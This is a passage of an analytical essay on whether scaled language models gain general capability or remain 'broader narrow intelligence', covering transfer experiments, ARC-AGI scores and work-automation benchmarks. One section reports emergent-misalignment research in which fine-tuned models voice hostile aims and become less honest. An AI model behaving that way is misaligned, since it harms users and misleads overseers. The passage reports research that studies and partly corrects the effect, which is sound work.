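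Supporters of scaling answer that few-shot learning was a change in breadth rather than another isolated success. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the computer game StarCraft II, was an isolated success. It beat top human players, but Sublime (2024) notes in *The AI Race* that at first it could play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it already knew. Even a weak human player can cope with a new map. Getting better at StarCraft II also did nothing to help AlphaStar translate text. By contrast, the same training improved GPT-3's translation, general knowledge and arithmetic, and a user could set it another task by typing a few examples.

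I would expect a real first step towards general capability to make many other tasks easier, and GPT-3's training did, so the reply is a good answer to the charge that language models are like AlphaStar. It does not fully answer Dreyfus, because a method could add hundreds of tasks and still not handle the ones that matter most. For example, it might do well only on subjects people have written about extensively.

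Bakshi gives a longer version of the sceptic's case. He lists 23 requirements of general intelligence, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics, and argues that benchmark gains do not show that a system meets them. One is that a system's words connect to things in the world and not just to other words. He also argues that the requirements belong to different levels of description, so progress on one does not carry over to the rest, and scaling alone cannot meet them all.

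That conclusion goes further than the premise allows. Economics may not reduce to neuroscience, but a child who grows up among other people acquires both a working brain and some grasp of bargaining. Two requirements can need separate explanations and still be met by one learning process. The first-step objection usually comes without a test that could refute it, but Bakshi improves on this by offering five predictions, each with a type of benchmark and a result that would prove him wrong.

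### Broader narrow intelligence

By 2026 sceptics could hardly deny that language models handle many kinds of task. Kriuk considers scale a triumph on coverage, the range of tasks a system can handle. But he thinks scale has had mixed results in getting systems to adapt to new tasks without human help, and has contributed essentially nothing to structural change. He therefore calls the result "broader narrow intelligence" and compares it to a very long pier, which extends our reach without crossing the gap.

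Kriuk also argues that larger models have made AI more dependent on people. He says that building, aligning and operating a frontier model in 2026 takes orders of magnitude more staff than a narrow model did in 2016. But total staff is a poor measure of this dependence, because the larger model has far more uses. If ten people built one narrow application and 5,000 people build a model with 10,000 applications, the number of people per application has fallen from ten to 0.5. Part A of the claim depends on how much additional human help the next application needs.

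Kriuk's claim about "broader narrow intelligence" is also hard to test as it stands. It says that scaled systems cover more of the tasks for which they were implicitly trained. If those tasks include everything people have written about, they cover most cognitive work, and a system could do nearly all of it and still count as narrow. If those tasks include only ones that closely resemble the training examples, the claim can be tested, because larger models should then keep failing on other tasks.

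An experiment could test this prediction against the scaling view. A developer would train several models by the same method, each with ten times as much computation as the one before. After training ended, researchers would invent unfamiliar work, perhaps the procedures of an imaginary hospital department with its own codes and priorities. They would count how many corrections each model needed before it worked as well as a competent new employee. Suppose the smallest model needed 400 corrections. On the scaling view, the larger ones might need 120, then 40, then 12. If scale only broadens narrow intelligence, they would all need about 400, even though the larger ones would do much better on familiar work.

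Such a test is better than a single score on new tasks, because people also do worse on unfamiliar work and nobody calls them narrow for it. The result depends on how the models change with scale and how they compare with people given the same instructions. Researchers would have to define "unfamiliar" in advance. Otherwise a sceptic could explain away any success by finding something similar in the training data, and a supporter could explain away any failure by calling the task unfair. Researchers would also have to keep the harness the same and prevent the developer from giving the models extra training on similar procedures.

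The evidence is mixed. GPT-3's use of examples improved with scale, which fits the scaling view, though its tasks may not have been new. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems can learn from experience, and reported that they appear to struggle to do so. That fits the sceptical view better, but only a comparison across models of increasing scale would show whether the weakness is shrinking. Experiments on transfer and results on ARC-AGI's unfamiliar puzzles come closer to the comparison that both sides need.

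The scaling argument depends heavily on what the fourth premise allows developers to add. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that the current recipe of pretraining, further training, tools and extra computation when the model is used is insufficient for human-level AGI. They list continual learning, better memory and reliable decision-making among the missing parts, and expect some of these to come from developing present methods. They also say that later training has begun to use as much computing as pretraining, or more. The scaling argument has therefore become a prediction that a modest number of additions will make a large pretrained model general.

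That prediction would fail if every gap needed its own fix. If a developer improves a model's memory once and the model then does better at billing, letters and research, the improvement is general. If the model needs separate training to remember what matters in each of those tasks, the developer is still adding applications one at a time.

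## Experiments on whether training carries over to new tasks

Researchers can find out whether an improvement is general by training a model on one task and testing it on others, or by inventing tests its developers could not prepare for. In both cases they have to distinguish a system that learns easily from one that has had a lot of practice.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet proposed a way to do this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the system has at the start, such as knowledge that programmers built in. Experience is the practice or data it then receives. Generalisation difficulty is how far a test goes beyond what the priors and experience already cover. Without the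 weights and averages in Chollet's full formula, a system that reaches the required skill at a task scores roughly:

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Noughts and crosses has only 5,478 possible positions, so a programmer could store the best move for every unfinished one, and the program would never lose. But it would score zero on Chollet's measure, because the stored moves cover the whole test and leave nothing to generalise. The program would have no move for a four-by-four board, whereas a child who has watched three games could try to play on one, even though they would sometimes lose on the ordinary board.

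Chollet warns that unlimited priors or experience, such as training data, can give a system high skill at any number of tasks even if it has little or no ability to generalise. Sceptics can use his definition of intelligence to say precisely how AI could gain applications forever and remain narrow.

Nobody can calculate the score for a language model, because what it learned from trillions of tokens can't be measured. Researchers have to test the consequences of each view instead. If models are handling more tasks but are still narrow, training should help only with tasks much like those in the training data. If they are gaining general capability, training should also help with tasks that look quite different.

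| Experiment | Expected if wider but still narrow | Expected if gaining general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model on mathematics and test it on other work | Little or no gain elsewhere | Gains in many kinds of work |
| Compare a model before and after reinforcement learning, with many attempts per problem | The earlier model can already solve whatever the later one solves | The later model solves problems that the earlier one never does |
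| Give a model that predicts well a new question about the same subject | It needs many new examples | It needs few, because it has learned the underlying law |
| Test models on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle | Scores collapse until developers prepare for it | Scores hold up, or recover without special preparation |

### Practising mathematics

Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether training in mathematics helps with other work. They took more than 20 reasoning models with publicly available weights, all strong at mathematics, and tested them on other reasoning tasks, such as science questions, programming and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions.

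They compared the results using a Transferability Index, which is essentially the relative gain in another field divided by the relative gain in mathematics. Suppose training raises a model's mathematics score from 50 to 60, a gain of 20%, and its science score from 60 to 63, a gain of 5%. The index is 5/20, or 25%. If the science score falls to 57 instead, the index is −25%.

Some models transferred their gains and others did not. To find out why, Huan and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. One imitated worked solutions from a stronger model. The other made its own attempts, and reinforcement learning rewarded the correct ones. The reinforcement learning version also improved outside mathematics, while the imitation version often became worse at general tasks. Imitation had changed the model's internal representations much more than reinforcement learning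 had.

A plausible explanation is that imitation trains the model to reproduce every word of somebody else's solution, including words that don't affect the answer. Reinforcement learning starts from what the model already writes and mainly strengthens what leads to success. That could include habits useful in many fields, such as checking a result or starting again after a mistake.

The experiment is good evidence that training on mathematics can improve performance on other tasks, but the controlled comparison used only one model, and the other tasks were established benchmarks rather than unfamiliar work. The same subject matter produced transfer under one training method and forgetting under another, which complicates the expected results in the table. We can't conclude that a model will remain narrow just because its training data covered one subject.

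### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning might improve a model without teaching it anything new, if it only makes the model more likely to produce answers it could already produce. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

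1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solves one problem 30% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. After training, the model solves the easier problem 90% of the time and never solves the harder one. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model's average success rate is 45% and the base model's is 16%. With 128 attempts at each, the trained model still solves only the easier problem, while the base model almost certainly solves the easier one and has a 92% chance of solving the harder one.

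Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and often overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts, a base model of 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version on one set of quantitative problems. Six popular reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results, and the set of problems a model could solve often shrank as training continued. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, could add new reasoning patterns.

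When a model is allowed many attempts at a question, a lucky guess can count as a success. The answers in one well-known mathematics contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of answering a given question correctly at least once. Yue and colleagues checked the written reasoning for some of the hardest problems and found valid solutions among the base models' answers, so luck does not explain the whole result.

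A more serious limitation is that the comparison suits short problems. If a job has ten steps and one mistake ruins it, a base model that gets each step right 30% of the time would need an average of about 170,000 attempts to finish it once. A trained model that gets each step right 90% of the time would need about three. The base model can do the job in the sense that Yue and colleagues measured, but it fails too often to be useful in practice. When work takes many steps, making good answers much more likely can amount to a new practical ability.

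Researchers at Nvidia reported a different result in 2025 with a method called ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and following instructions. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt, and it improved most on the tasks the starting model had handled worst. On some mathematics tests, however, it did not solve a wider range of problems than the starting model, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

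The two results are compatible if the amount and variety of practice matter. The Nvidia team also started with a small model, which left more room for improvement. In addition, a model that fails every sampled attempt at a problem might still be able to solve it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) sides with the Nvidia team and argues for training on a planned sequence of problems. Yue and colleagues' findings are therefore better evidence about the training methods of early 2025 than about what reinforcement learning can ever do. But they do show that a higher score after such training doesn't prove that a model has gained a new ability.

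### Predicting orbits without learning gravitation

Johannes Kepler could describe planetary orbits accurately, but he did not have the law of gravitation that Isaac Newton later found. Under Newton's law, the force between two bodies is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The law explains orbits and also applies to tides and falling apples, so someone who knows it can answer questions that Kepler's description does not cover.

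Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network would learn the law of gravitation by learning to predict orbits. They trained a transformer on orbits in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. They then gave it a small amount of training on a related task, calculating the force on a planet. If the network had already represented gravitation, a few examples should have been enough for it to learn this task.

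The network predicted the forces badly. When the researchers looked for a formula that described its answers, they found a strange one unlike Newton's law, and different samples of solar systems gave different formulas. The network had apparently learned methods that worked well for continuing orbits but were little use for anything else.

The researchers found a similar shortcut in networks trained on the board game Othello. Two boards can have discs in different places but allow the same next moves. The networks tended to treat such boards as alike, because predicting a legal move did not require telling them apart. Across the experiments, models whose learning fitted the true structure better on the test also did better when trained on new tasks that depended on that structure.

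These results count against the assumption that good prediction always produces a reusable understanding of the subject. They are weaker evidence about large language models, because the orbit network was trained only on orbits, and nothing in that training favoured a law that also covers falling apples. More varied data might have made the shortcuts less useful, as it did for Li and Webb's small networks. Vafa and colleagues also gave some of the force data to general language models, including o3, and these did not recover the law either. Such models can state Newton's law when asked, so their difficulty was in recognising that it applied to an unlabelled set of numbers.

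### When narrow training changes behaviour widely

Training on a narrow subject can also change a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or expressed hostile aims, compared with almost none from the original model. The effect, known as emergent misalignment, did not appear when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a computer-security class.

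Researchers later found the same effect with other models and subjects. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then added an internal pattern associated with honesty, taken from the original model, to the fine-tuned model's activity as it wrote. The honesty score rose to 79.4% and the rate of misaligned answers fell to 24.2%. Training on bad financial advice had apparently affected a general feature of the model, which the researchers could partly correct without further training on finance.

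Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that narrow fine-tuning makes models behave worse on some questions than on others. The model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted which questions would be affected. The internal changes that fine-tuning caused on training questions also overlapped considerably with those it caused on unrelated questions. How far training carries over therefore seems to depend on connections the model already had.

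The sceptic can fairly object that none of these models became more capable. They picked up a disposition in one task and showed it in others. But the experiments refute the simple picture of narrow AI in which training for one application leaves the others unchanged. If the hospital's supplier fine-tunes its model to write letters, it also needs to check whether the model now handles the rota differently.

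### The ARC-AGI tests

The studies so far used subjects that already appear in models' training data. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles so that this kind of prior exposure would help less. They assume only basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as what an object is, and each uses a rule the solver has not seen before.

o3 did much better than earlier models on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. When ARC Prize (2025) launched a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, it said results on the original had shown when, in late 2024, AI "moved beyond pure memorization". But the released o3 scored below 3% on ARC-AGI-2, so what it had learned about coloured grids did not carry over to harder puzzles in the same format.

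By December 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. The company Poetiq got 54% at $30 per puzzle by building a refinement loop around Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Chollet and colleagues report that the winners of that year's competition, which drew 1,455 teams and limited how much computation they could use, scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle.

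Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a program with no neural network that searches for a short set of rules to explain each puzzle, guided by hand-written detectors for basic patterns. They report a score of 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at about $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the winning network from the 2025 competition, the program scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. The work is self-published, and its makers had access to the public puzzles. Still, it suggests that a program can get a modest score from well-chosen built-in knowledge, without anything like general capability.

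ARC-AGI-3 replaced the static puzzles with games. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that people made each game by hand and that players get no instructions, rules or stated goal. They have to press buttons, see what changes and work out how to win. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation had solved all 135 games, while every leading model scored below 1%. The best score at launch was 0.37%, which ARC Prize revised to 0.50% in April.

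| Test | Early score | Later score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7% (o3 preview, December 2024) | Over four years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Below 3% (o3, April 2025) | 54% (Poetiq's system, December 2025) | Eight months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, standard harness, September 2026) | Just over five months |

Scores fell almost to zero with each new version of ARC-AGI, which fits the view that AI can do a wider range of tasks but is still narrow. Scores recovered much faster over time, which fits that view less well unless developers also became faster at preparing for the tests. The percentages are not directly comparable across versions, because ARC-AGI-3 measures more than whether a player finishes.

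### What 62.7% and 99.9% measure

For each level of a game, ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions the model took with a human baseline. The Decoder gives the formula as:

(human actions / AI actions)²

A model that takes 100 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 1% for that level. Taking fewer actions than the baseline doesn't raise the score above 100%. Later levels count for more. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%, so a score of 62.7% doesn't mean that a model finished 62.7% of the games.

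At launch, the baseline was the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, instead defines it as the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. If ARC Prize also used this easier baseline to calculate the scores, the change would explain little of the rise. For example, if the median player needs 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best, the change would multiply a low score by at most 2.25, turning 0.50% into about 1.1%.

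OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another harness on the same set of games. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, gives the model all the information it needs about the game, but the model has to decide what to write in its notes for later. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses the record when it grows long.

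The choice of harness affects Astra's score more than its reasoning effort does. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness with reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard harness. On the games it solved in both, it used 49% fewer tokens in the provider's harness. The 62.7% is fairer for comparing models from different companies, while the 99.9% is closer to what a customer could get from Astra.

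Earlier low scores were therefore partly due to poor memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes retaining the reasoning of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and compressing its long records. With these settings, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first. Memory does not fully explain the low scores, though. In the standard harness, Sol scored only 7.8%, while Astra scored 62.7%. Even if the settings tripled Sol's score to about 23%, it would still be far below Astra's result in the provider's harness.

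ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it solved. It had tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. In the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. By this measure, Astra learned the games at least as efficiently as a typical person.

It was much less cost-efficient. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or at least $139 per game, since there are only 135 games in total. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

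### Whether OpenAI could have trained for the test

Astra's scores come from semi-private games, which ARC Prize does not publish, so OpenAI could not simply have given it the answers. However, testing a commercial model means sending the games to its developer's servers. An earlier experiment with Duke University showed that preparing for one game can be little help with another. Using a hand-designed harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder.

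Practice on many similar games is a better candidate explanation for the high score. Anyone can play the public games, and a developer could produce thousands more with the same kind of controls and hidden goals. This would extend the trade in training environments to puzzles. OpenAI had also clearly been studying the test before it released Astra. Practice might have made such games routine, which would fit the high score with reasoning set to "none", but a generally capable model might also score well without such practice.

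Some of Astra's behaviour suggests transfer from programming. It recorded the positions of objects and the order of planned moves in a compact, algebra-like shorthand of its own. In another harness, where it could run code, it started a maze game by writing a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' movements. This approach can work without training on that particular game. Astra may have been applying general programming skill to a new subject, although practice with similar games could have taught it when to do so.

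ARC Prize's report does not compare Astra with a version that had never practised on such games, which would largely settle how much of the rise came from targeted practice. Even if most of it did, the practice would still have transferred to unfamiliar games, because the games in the test were new to the model. It is not known whether the practice also transferred beyond games.

This is also a weakness in using action counts to measure Chollet's kind of intelligence. The counts cover a player's experience inside the game but not what the player learned beforehand. People also have earlier experience, including with video games. ARC Prize tries to make the comparison fair by relying on basic knowledge that everyone has, but that works less well if a developer can give a model far more relevant practice than any person gets in a lifetime.

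### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games behave the same way every time and have definite goals, unlike much of life. After Astra's result, ARC Prize called the model a "step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation.

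This was consistent with Chollet's earlier position. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports from the launch that he would regard any rapid rise in scores as real progress towards AGI. A sceptic who accepted the test on those terms must now accept that some progress occurred, even if developers prepared for the test.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that tests of this kind may measure aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle and not general intelligence. It also notes that Chollet's definition does not consider whether a system sets its own goals, so Deutsch could accept every ARC result and still deny that the model thinks. The scores on ARC Prize's first two tests make the objection about puzzles harder for the organization to dismiss, because success on the first did not reliably predict success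 on the second.

### How far transfer reaches

The experiments show that training on one task can affect others. Practice in mathematics can help with other reasoning, and training on a few thousand examples of bad code can change a model's answers about politics. But the network that predicted orbits failed on a question about the same planets, so how similar two subjects seem to people is a poor guide to whether training will carry over.

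Whether the new task uses something the model already represents seems to be a better guide to transfer. Astra could treat an unfamiliar game as a program to write, and training Llama on bad financial advice acted on a general feature connected with honesty. The orbit network had no representation of force for the new task to use. If this is right, pretraining on varied data helps transfer by giving later training more representations to use, and it may be more useful to ask which tasks models still lack relevant representations for than to ask whether they generalise.

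The studies cover little work that lasts for months, has no clear test of success or depends on one employer's habits. Sceptics such as Patel now base their argument on these tasks. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation, where nobody specifies the right answer in advance. Such a test would cover some of the missing work, but judges would have to agree on what counts as an innovation, and it would still not show whether a model could learn one employer's habits, such as the preferences of a hospital's consultants.

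## What the dispute changes in forecasts

An employer can use AI without settling whether it is general. If developers sold a good program for every office task in a hospital, the hospital could automate its offices even if nobody had built an AGI. Forecasters therefore need to distinguish when AI will do most paid work from when a system with general capability will first exist.

A general system could arrive before or after AI has large economic effects. A laboratory might build one in 2030, and hospitals might then spend ten years connecting it to their records and agreeing who is liable for its mistakes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review whose prose came mostly from language models under human direction, distinguishes when a capability first exists, when products use it, and when it measurably affects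 the economy. It points out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

The table shows how different answers to the dispute over narrow and general AI affect each date.

| If this is true | AI does most paid work | A general system exists |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling, with modest additions, produces general capability | Sooner, at a pace set by adoption and the cost of robots | Sooner |
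| Developers can prepare AI for nearly any task, but each task needs its own preparation | Soon for common office tasks, much later for rare ones | Later, after a new idea |
| Some tasks are beyond present methods, however much data developers collect | Progress slows once mainly those tasks remain | Later, after a new idea |
| No program can be general | Possible only if most work is regular enough for narrow systems | Never |

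According to Sarma and colleagues, people who are confident in scaling tend to expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think a few targeted innovations are needed tend to expect it in the mid-2030s or 2040s, and those who think deep learning has fundamental limits tend to expect it in the 2050s or later. The dispute can therefore change the forecast date of a general system by decades. It has less effect on forecasts for automating common office tasks, which developers might achieve even if they had to prepare AI for each task.

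### Automating office work without new research

In a May 2025 interview with Patel, the Anthropic researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken argued that existing algorithms could automate office work even if research stalled. They thought current training methods could teach a model almost any office task, given enough of the right data, and that companies would collect this data even one task at a time because it would cost so little compared with the wages paid for the work. A sceptic could accept all of this and still hold part C of the claim, that such growth is not general capability and does not lead to it.

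Judging by the prices of training environments, Douglas and Bricken's argument is strong for common tasks and much weaker for the local ones that Patel emphasises. On the earlier figures, preparing a model for one application costs about $1.04 million. If the task takes up a tenth of the time of workers who each cost $60,000 a year, the model saves $6,000 per worker a year. It would recover its preparation cost within a year if it took over the task for about 173 workers, and far more people than that reconcile invoices. But if only 20 clerks at one hospital do the task, recovering the cost would take almost nine years, not counting the cost of running the model and checking its work.

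Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, went further after the announcement of the Riemann proof. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as saying that intelligence no longer keeps models from greatly surpassing people in every field, and that the remaining limits are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". By plumbing he appears to mean the infrastructure that connects a model to the work. As evidence, he cites o3, which was solving the hardest problems in a well-known mathematics contest by December 2024, and argues that those problems demand more intellectual ability than most people's everyday work. He says the two years since then have gone into supplying what the models lacked, which produced the advances in programming and agents.

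His comparison assumes that contest problems and jobs differ mainly in how much intelligence they require. A contest problem contains everything the solver needs, whereas a new hospital secretary has to find out which facts matter and whom to ask. "Know-how" covers much of what Patel says models fail to learn, but using that term doesn't settle whether models can acquire it by themselves. Wang's forecast belongs in the table's first row if they can, and in the second if people have to supply the know-how separately for each field.

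### What agents achieve on real projects

Wang was also a senior author on *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether AI can finish paid work. The test uses 240 projects that people had completed for pay or as samples of professional work, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. They include architectural drawings, animations, games and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the original brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

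The best agent at launch, Manus, scored 2.5%. Many failures were elementary, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Evaluators found corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% of the agents' submissions, incomplete work in 35.7% and poor quality in 45.6%. Some submissions had more than one of these faults. Wang might reasonably blame the corrupted files on the software around the model, but poor quality is harder to explain that way.

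Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in July 2026, although stronger harnesses also contributed to the new results. Hinchcliffe (2026), an industry analyst, reports in the article *The Looming Labor Cliff* that in Anthropic's November comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 about 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%.

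| Date | Leading agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's Cowork harness | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The rate has been doubling roughly every three months. This can't continue for long, because one more doubling would bring the rate to 83% and the next would exceed 100%.

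Such a rise can have almost no commercial effect at first and a large one later. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for a project, and running an agent and checking its work costs $30. The client tries the agent first and hires the freelancer if it fails. Compared with hiring the freelancer directly, the client loses an average of $25 per project at a 2.5% success rate, breaks even at 15%, and saves about $53 at 41.3%. The example assumes that the client can recognise bad work cheaply, which is easy with an eight-second video and harder with an engineering drawing.

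The automation rate also counts a small job the same as a large one. At launch, Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, which made up only 1.2% of the total value. The index excludes physical work, teamwork and projects that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring. It covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so even a perfect score would leave out much of what people are paid to do at a computer.

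The grading creates a difficulty for Douglas and Bricken too. Mazeika and colleagues used human evaluators because automated systems could not judge such varied work, and each judgement took 11.4 minutes on average. If a developer used reinforcement learning on 300 similar projects, with 64 attempts at each, grading every attempt once would take about 3,600 hours. A developer could manage that for a common kind of work, but it is far slower than checking whether a program passes its tests.

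Mazeika and colleagues also connect the two forecasts. Electronic calculators replaced people who calculated for a living, but could not do the jobs those people took next. They argue that an AI that automated all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably share many of people's general skills, so it could take on new jobs as they arose. The quoted condition matters because, if developers had paid to train the system on each current job, its success would be weak evidence that it could learn the next one.

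### Shorter tasks and one employer's work

Models did much better on GDPval, a test OpenAI published in 2025, than on the Remote Labor Index. Professionals from 44 occupations set tasks based on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared a model's output with a person's without knowing which was which. In the first results, they rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the human's on about 48% of tasks, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

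Manus scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index in the same autumn that Opus 4.1 scored about 48% on GDPval. The agents differed, but the gap is probably due mainly to the different kinds of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which suit language models, while many of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index require consistency across several files or an eye for design. Both tests provide clear instructions. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect higher scores on such tests to go with greater usefulness, but conclude that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to imply that AI could automate a whole profession.

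Epoch AI has tried to include more of the surrounding work by testing models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. The models have to gather context and use tools, and staff judge the results by the standard they expect of one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65% of the marks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested, including the two newer ones, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

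These results are evidence against the view that models with high benchmark scores can already replace office staff. But they come from one small employer, and a manager can use a draft that earns 65% of the marks if someone else finishes it. They also measure how well a system performs a task, not whether it improves over six months in the job.

None of these tests covers manual work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, and that the tasks robots can perform take up 34% of working hours. If those tasks also account for three-quarters of the time spent on physical work, then physical work takes up about 45% of working hours. An AI that did all other work, including all the talking and caring, would then cover only about 55% of working hours.

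Robots can compete with workers on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. Anthropic calculates that this share will take 40 years to reach 10% if robot prices fall as they have in the past. A general system might help engineers build cheaper robots sooner, so the past trend is least reliable if a general system arrives early. Without such help, AI could do most paid work only if it took over nearly all office and personal work.

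### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change work over decades, as electricity did. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides based on their 2025 essay of the same name, separates invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation. A new language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is an innovation. Early adoption is when people start to use the editor, and adaptation is when they eventually change how they work because of it. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes a similar case in law. A developer releases a better model and another company builds a legal research tool on it, but someone still has to persuade law firms to adopt the tool.

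Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress towards generality as a ladder. On the lowest rung, engineers build a new machine for each task. A programmable computer needs only a new program, machine learning needs a new set of examples, and a pretrained language model may need only an instruction. Each rung reduces the effort of adding an application, much as in the earlier calculation about a million tasks. On this view, there need not be a sharp boundary between narrow and general systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect developers to need experience from real use before they can climb further, so slow adoption would delay general capability as well as automation.

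They have several reasons to expect adoption to be slow. A model that usually succeeds may still be too unreliable for a product, especially where mistakes injure people. Developers often learn what can go wrong only by running a system in real conditions, as the makers of self-driving cars did. Organisations also have to rearrange their work. Factories gained little from electricity when they only replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor. They gained much more after they redesigned their buildings around many small motors. Sarma and colleagues report that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began adopting electricity.

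One objection to comparing AI with electricity is that a sufficiently capable AI could help organisations adopt it, whereas electricity could not help anyone redesign a factory. The AI could write the software that connects it to a hospital's records, train the staff and adapt to their habits. New firms could also organise themselves around AI from the start, without waiting for old ones to change. This is a good reason not to predict the pace of AI adoption from the history of electricity. The objection is less persuasive about licences, liability and patients' trust, because a hospital can't settle those by installing more capable software.

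So far, AI use has grown faster than its measured benefits. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but research on Denmark's labour market, which Sarma and colleagues cite, found minimal effects on the wider economy up to early 2024.

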